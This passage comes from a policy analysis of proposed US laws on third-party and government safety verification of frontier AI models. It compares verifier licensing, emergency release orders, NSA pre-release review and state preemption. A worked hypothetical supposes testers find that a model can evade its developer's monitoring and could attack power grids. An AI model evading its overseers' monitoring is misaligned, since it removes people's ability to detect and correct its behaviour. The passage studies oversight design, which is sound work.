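3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
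4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its response, with the verifier's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.
5. If new information overturns an earlier conclusion, the verifier sends a supplementary report within seven days.
6. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent risk of catastrophe, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

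A developer that refused access or didn't publish could face a fine of up to $1 million a day. There would be no fine for releasing a model that the verifier considers unsafe. Only the Commerce Secretary could stop the release, by issuing an emergency order after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order after a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the provisional order, and could challenge a final order in court. The maximum fine for disobeying an order would be $10 million a day.

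Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this model of licensed verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have tools it could use before a catastrophe is imminent. So even a strong supporter of the design thinks there are too few options between a published criticism and a shutdown. The June draft was even weaker. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that the draft gave no federal agency a veto over a model's release.

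The emergency powers would also restrain the government, because they would be the only legal way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent risk of catastrophe. The Secretary would have to give Congress a copy of each order within three days and publish final orders, with redactions. The Institute for Law & AI had criticised the government for improvising a response to one developer, without due process, under powers that were not designed for advanced AI. Officials could probably still get round the emergency rules by giving a different reason for restricting a model, such as ordinary export control.

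A rival bill, sponsored by the Democrat Ted Lieu, would instead let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

### How a licence could control findings

Under H.R. 9925, a verifier that lost its licence would lose all its clients. It may therefore soften a report without being asked, for fear that an official will revoke its licence.

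The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if, among other grounds, models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored adequate advice. This rule would penalise lenient verifiers but pose little risk to strict ones, and it is close to the "vigilant" incentive that Bova and colleagues recommend.

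Other grounds for revocation would be easier to use against a critic. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke a licence on finding that new technology had made the verifier's methods obsolete, or that the verifier had departed from its approved plan in a way that seriously impaired its work. Testing methods for AI go out of date quickly, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is notoriously difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. An official who wanted to revoke a licence could nearly always find a credible fault in the verifier's methods.

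The Under Secretary could also influence findings before testing began. Applicants would have to submit a plan with their benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would have to judge every element adequate before granting a licence. The Under Secretary might never approve a plan to test for something the administration preferred not to know about.

The bill seems designed to prevent capture only by the AI industry. Wherever it requires verifiers to be independent, it means independent of that industry. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the market for verifiers and on anything that threatened their independence from the industry.

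The immunity from lawsuits is similarly one-sided, protecting a verifier that was too lenient better than one that was too strict. Victims of an AI catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The immunity doesn't appear to cover a developer's claim that a harsh report cost it sales or disclosed a secret.

American administrative law already provides some safeguards. An agency must normally give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before revoking the licence, with an exception for public safety, and courts can overturn an arbitrary decision. The bill would also set up expert panels to advise on granting and revoking licences, but the Under Secretary would write the rules for forming them and could ignore their advice.

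The most useful safeguard is probably the simultaneous delivery of reports. By the time an official could begin to revoke a licence, the developer would already have the report and be legally required to publish it. State attorneys general could also ask for the reports. Most are elected, and none works for the president. The bill is unclear about whether they would get unredacted copies.

Simultaneous delivery protects the report that caused the dispute but not the verifier's later reports. To protect those, Congress could give verifiers the same rights that the bill gives developers facing an emergency order, including a prompt hearing at which the government must justify its decision. It could also let a verifier finish and deliver any assessment in progress before its licence ends, and ask the Government Accountability Office to look for pressure from officials as well as companies. None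 of these changes would require protecting the Under Secretary from dismissal, which the Supreme Court would probably not allow for an official who grants licences.

### Compulsory review by the government

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, MeriTalk reports. His American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to their most powerful models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The Commerce Department would write the rules with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials.

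The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check a model for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead anyway if the government did not finish in time. Gottheimer says in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* that the purpose is not to stop AI or stifle innovation.

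This design fits the pattern that Stein and colleagues found in other industries, because the tests involve sensitive information and a failure could seriously harm outsiders. It would also solve the access problem, which neither METR nor the American institute can solve through voluntary requests.

The NSA is hardly independent of the government, though. The president chooses its head, it reports to the Defense Secretary, and it is very secretive. It might also want to use the cyberattack abilities it was supposed to warn about. China's release test shows how an agency that controls releases can make developers satisfy its own priorities, which in that case include political content. The NSA would have different priorities, but it would still use them to decide which models counted as dangerous. MeriTalk does not list loss of human control among the risks that the review covers.

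### One unwelcome report under three laws

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on 20 May and the administration wants it for the armed forces. On 1 May, testers conclude that the model can evade its developer's monitoring and could soon attack power grids. The three bills differ in who could stop their report or act on it.

| Bill | Who can stop the report | Who can act on it | What the public learns |
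|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | The institute's director, or the Commerce Secretary by replacing the director | Nobody, under this law | Whatever the director decides to publish |
| H.R. 9925 | Nobody can stop its delivery, but the developer can redact the public copy | Commerce Secretary | A redacted report by 31 May, if it is a regular one |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA's head and his superiors | The NSA, through recommendations that the developer must carry out | Probably nothing |

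Under H.R. 9363, the testers would work for the institute. Its director could send the finding straight to the National Security Council, so the White House would probably hear about it. But the council serves the president, who wants the model. If the director then tried to publish the finding, the Commerce Secretary could dismiss him and appoint someone more cautious, and the developer could object that the report used information it had supplied. The release would go ahead on 20 May. A private evaluator with the same finding could publish only what its contract with the developer allowed.

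H.R. 9925 would make the report much harder to suppress. The Under Secretary and the developer would both receive it on 1 May, and the verifier would have to refer the danger to the Commerce Secretary by 4 May. The Secretary would not have to act, however, and the bill requires a written explanation and a notice to Congress only if the Secretary issues an order. The developer could therefore legally release the model on 20 May, two days before the verifier had to say whether the promised fixes were adequate and 11 days before the report had to be public.

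Even then, the public might not see the warning. The duty to publish covers regular reports but not the supplementary ones that verifiers send about new findings. A careful verifier could avoid this gap by calling its warning a regular report, since the bill lets verifiers report more often than every six months. The developer could also redact the public copy to protect national security, and an administration that wanted the model would have little reason to object to the redactions.

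A state attorney general could ask for a review of the redactions, but the Under Secretary would decide the outcome. The attorney general could also sue a developer that failed to publish. That lawsuit would have to wait if the US Attorney General brought a case over the same violation, so a slow federal lawsuit could protect the developer from state action. The Under Secretary could also order a second assessment to check the first. This power is sensible and resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but an official could also use it to look for a more convenient answer.

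Under Gottheimer's bill, a private verifier seems to have no formal role, so the NSA would need to find the problem itself. If it did, and recommended changes, the developer would generally have to make them before release. Of the three bills, only this one would let the testers hold back the model. But it would also let a president overrule them more quietly than the other two would, by telling the agency to drop the recommendation or let the deadline pass. If the review began on 1 May and the agency took its extension, the model could go on sale after 30 June without any official having approved it.

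H.R. 9925 comes closest to protecting the finding. A small amendment would make it considerably stronger by requiring the Secretary to answer every referral in writing within a few days and send the answer to the relevant committees. The Secretary could still allow the release but would have to take responsibility for it.

### State law

State officials do not answer to the president, so state law could protect an auditor whose report the federal government disliked. California legislators introduced two such bills in 2025. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would have let the state's elected attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits. Neither the president nor the governor can dismiss the attorney general, so the approving authority would have been more independent than the one in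 H.R. 9925. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct.

Other state laws put duties directly on developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of statute H.R. 9925 was meant to displace. The June draft's rules on safety frameworks closely followed the existing state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

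As introduced, H.R. 9925 would stop states from placing new obligations on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. Ordinary consumer and civil rights laws would still apply. SB 813 might have been allowed too, since certification was voluntary, and so might much of AB 1405, which regulated auditors.

That changed, at least on paper, on 19 November, when Trahan published an outline that would let state laws stand if they protect people better than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). This would give auditors a second authority to turn to. Courts would presumably have to decide which laws were more protective, which is not always obvious. For example, a state might require more frequent audits but allow more redactions.

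Developers' main objection is the cost of following many different rules. The head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told a panel in December that inconsistent rules could especially burden small businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This argument is stronger against differing state rules for ordinary AI products than against extra audits of the largest developers, which can afford them.

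States are also less independent of the federal government than their legal position suggests. In 2026, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an "unfixable bill", and the bill died in the senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The letter probably hurt the bill's chances, though it may not have been the only reason the bill failed. Four months later, Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a primary, and he plans to try again to pass the legislation.

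The federal government has also used money and lawsuits against state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband funds. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before a court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's complaint that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

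A 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI tools used in hiring offers some evidence about compulsory AI audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) reports that the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It also warns that badly designed assessments can miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. These concerns are relevant to H.R. 9925, whose verifiers would look only at catastrophic risks.

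### Who hires and pays the verifier

H.R. 9925 lets each very large developer pick its own verifier, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill bans payment that depends on the result and forbids the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. For licensed verifiers, it leaves the details to the Under Secretary's rules. The bill doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must at least disclose when they change auditors, and Congress could easily copy that rule.

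A common fund would require few changes to the bill, which already makes large developers pay a registration fee to cover the government's costs. Congress could add a levy for verification and let the Under Secretary pay verifiers from it. This would reduce developers' influence over verifiers, but verifiers would then depend on the Commerce Department for their income as well as their licences. Congress could limit the department's discretion by fixing verifiers' fees in advance and requiring payment whatever they found.

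Random assignment has a similar weakness, because an official could remove a strict verifier from the list before the draw. A lottery therefore works best when verifiers are strongly protected against losing their licences. With so few verifiers, a lottery might also assign one that lacked the right expertise, though the bill would let that verifier subcontract specialised work.

Embedded evaluators would gain the most from a statute. H.R. 9925 would give verifiers timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, which METR now has at Anthropic only by agreement. Developers could still impose confidentiality rules, but only narrow ones. But the bill gives verifiers no independent right to publish, which METR has under its contract. Without that right, a law could leave the public with less information than the best voluntary agreement already provides.

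### Help from foreign institutes

A foreign institute can publish a finding that American officials would rather suppress, because they can't dismiss its director. H.R. 9363 would let the American institute share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in countries the law treats as adversaries.

Such cooperation would still depend on the American government's goodwill. Sharing would be optional under H.R. 9363, and the bill would not stop the White House from asking developers to withhold their models from foreign testers, as the White House reportedly did in September. International evaluation therefore protects least when a government has already decided to keep a finding secret.

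### Where the bills stand

None of these federal bills had become law by early December 2026. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0 in June, after adding a requirement to develop standards for AI agents. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

H.R. 9925 has been with two House committees since 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Trahan had not released the full text of her rewritten version by 29 November. Gottheimer introduced his bill with Mike Lawler, a Republican, on 10 November, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee.

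All of these bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House, according to Lau and colleagues, but they don't agree on a design. The House Democrats' commission on AI, which Gottheimer co-chairs, did not support the draft that Trahan and Obernolte published in June, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The new majority will have to choose between Trahan's private verifiers and Gottheimer's intelligence agency, or use both.
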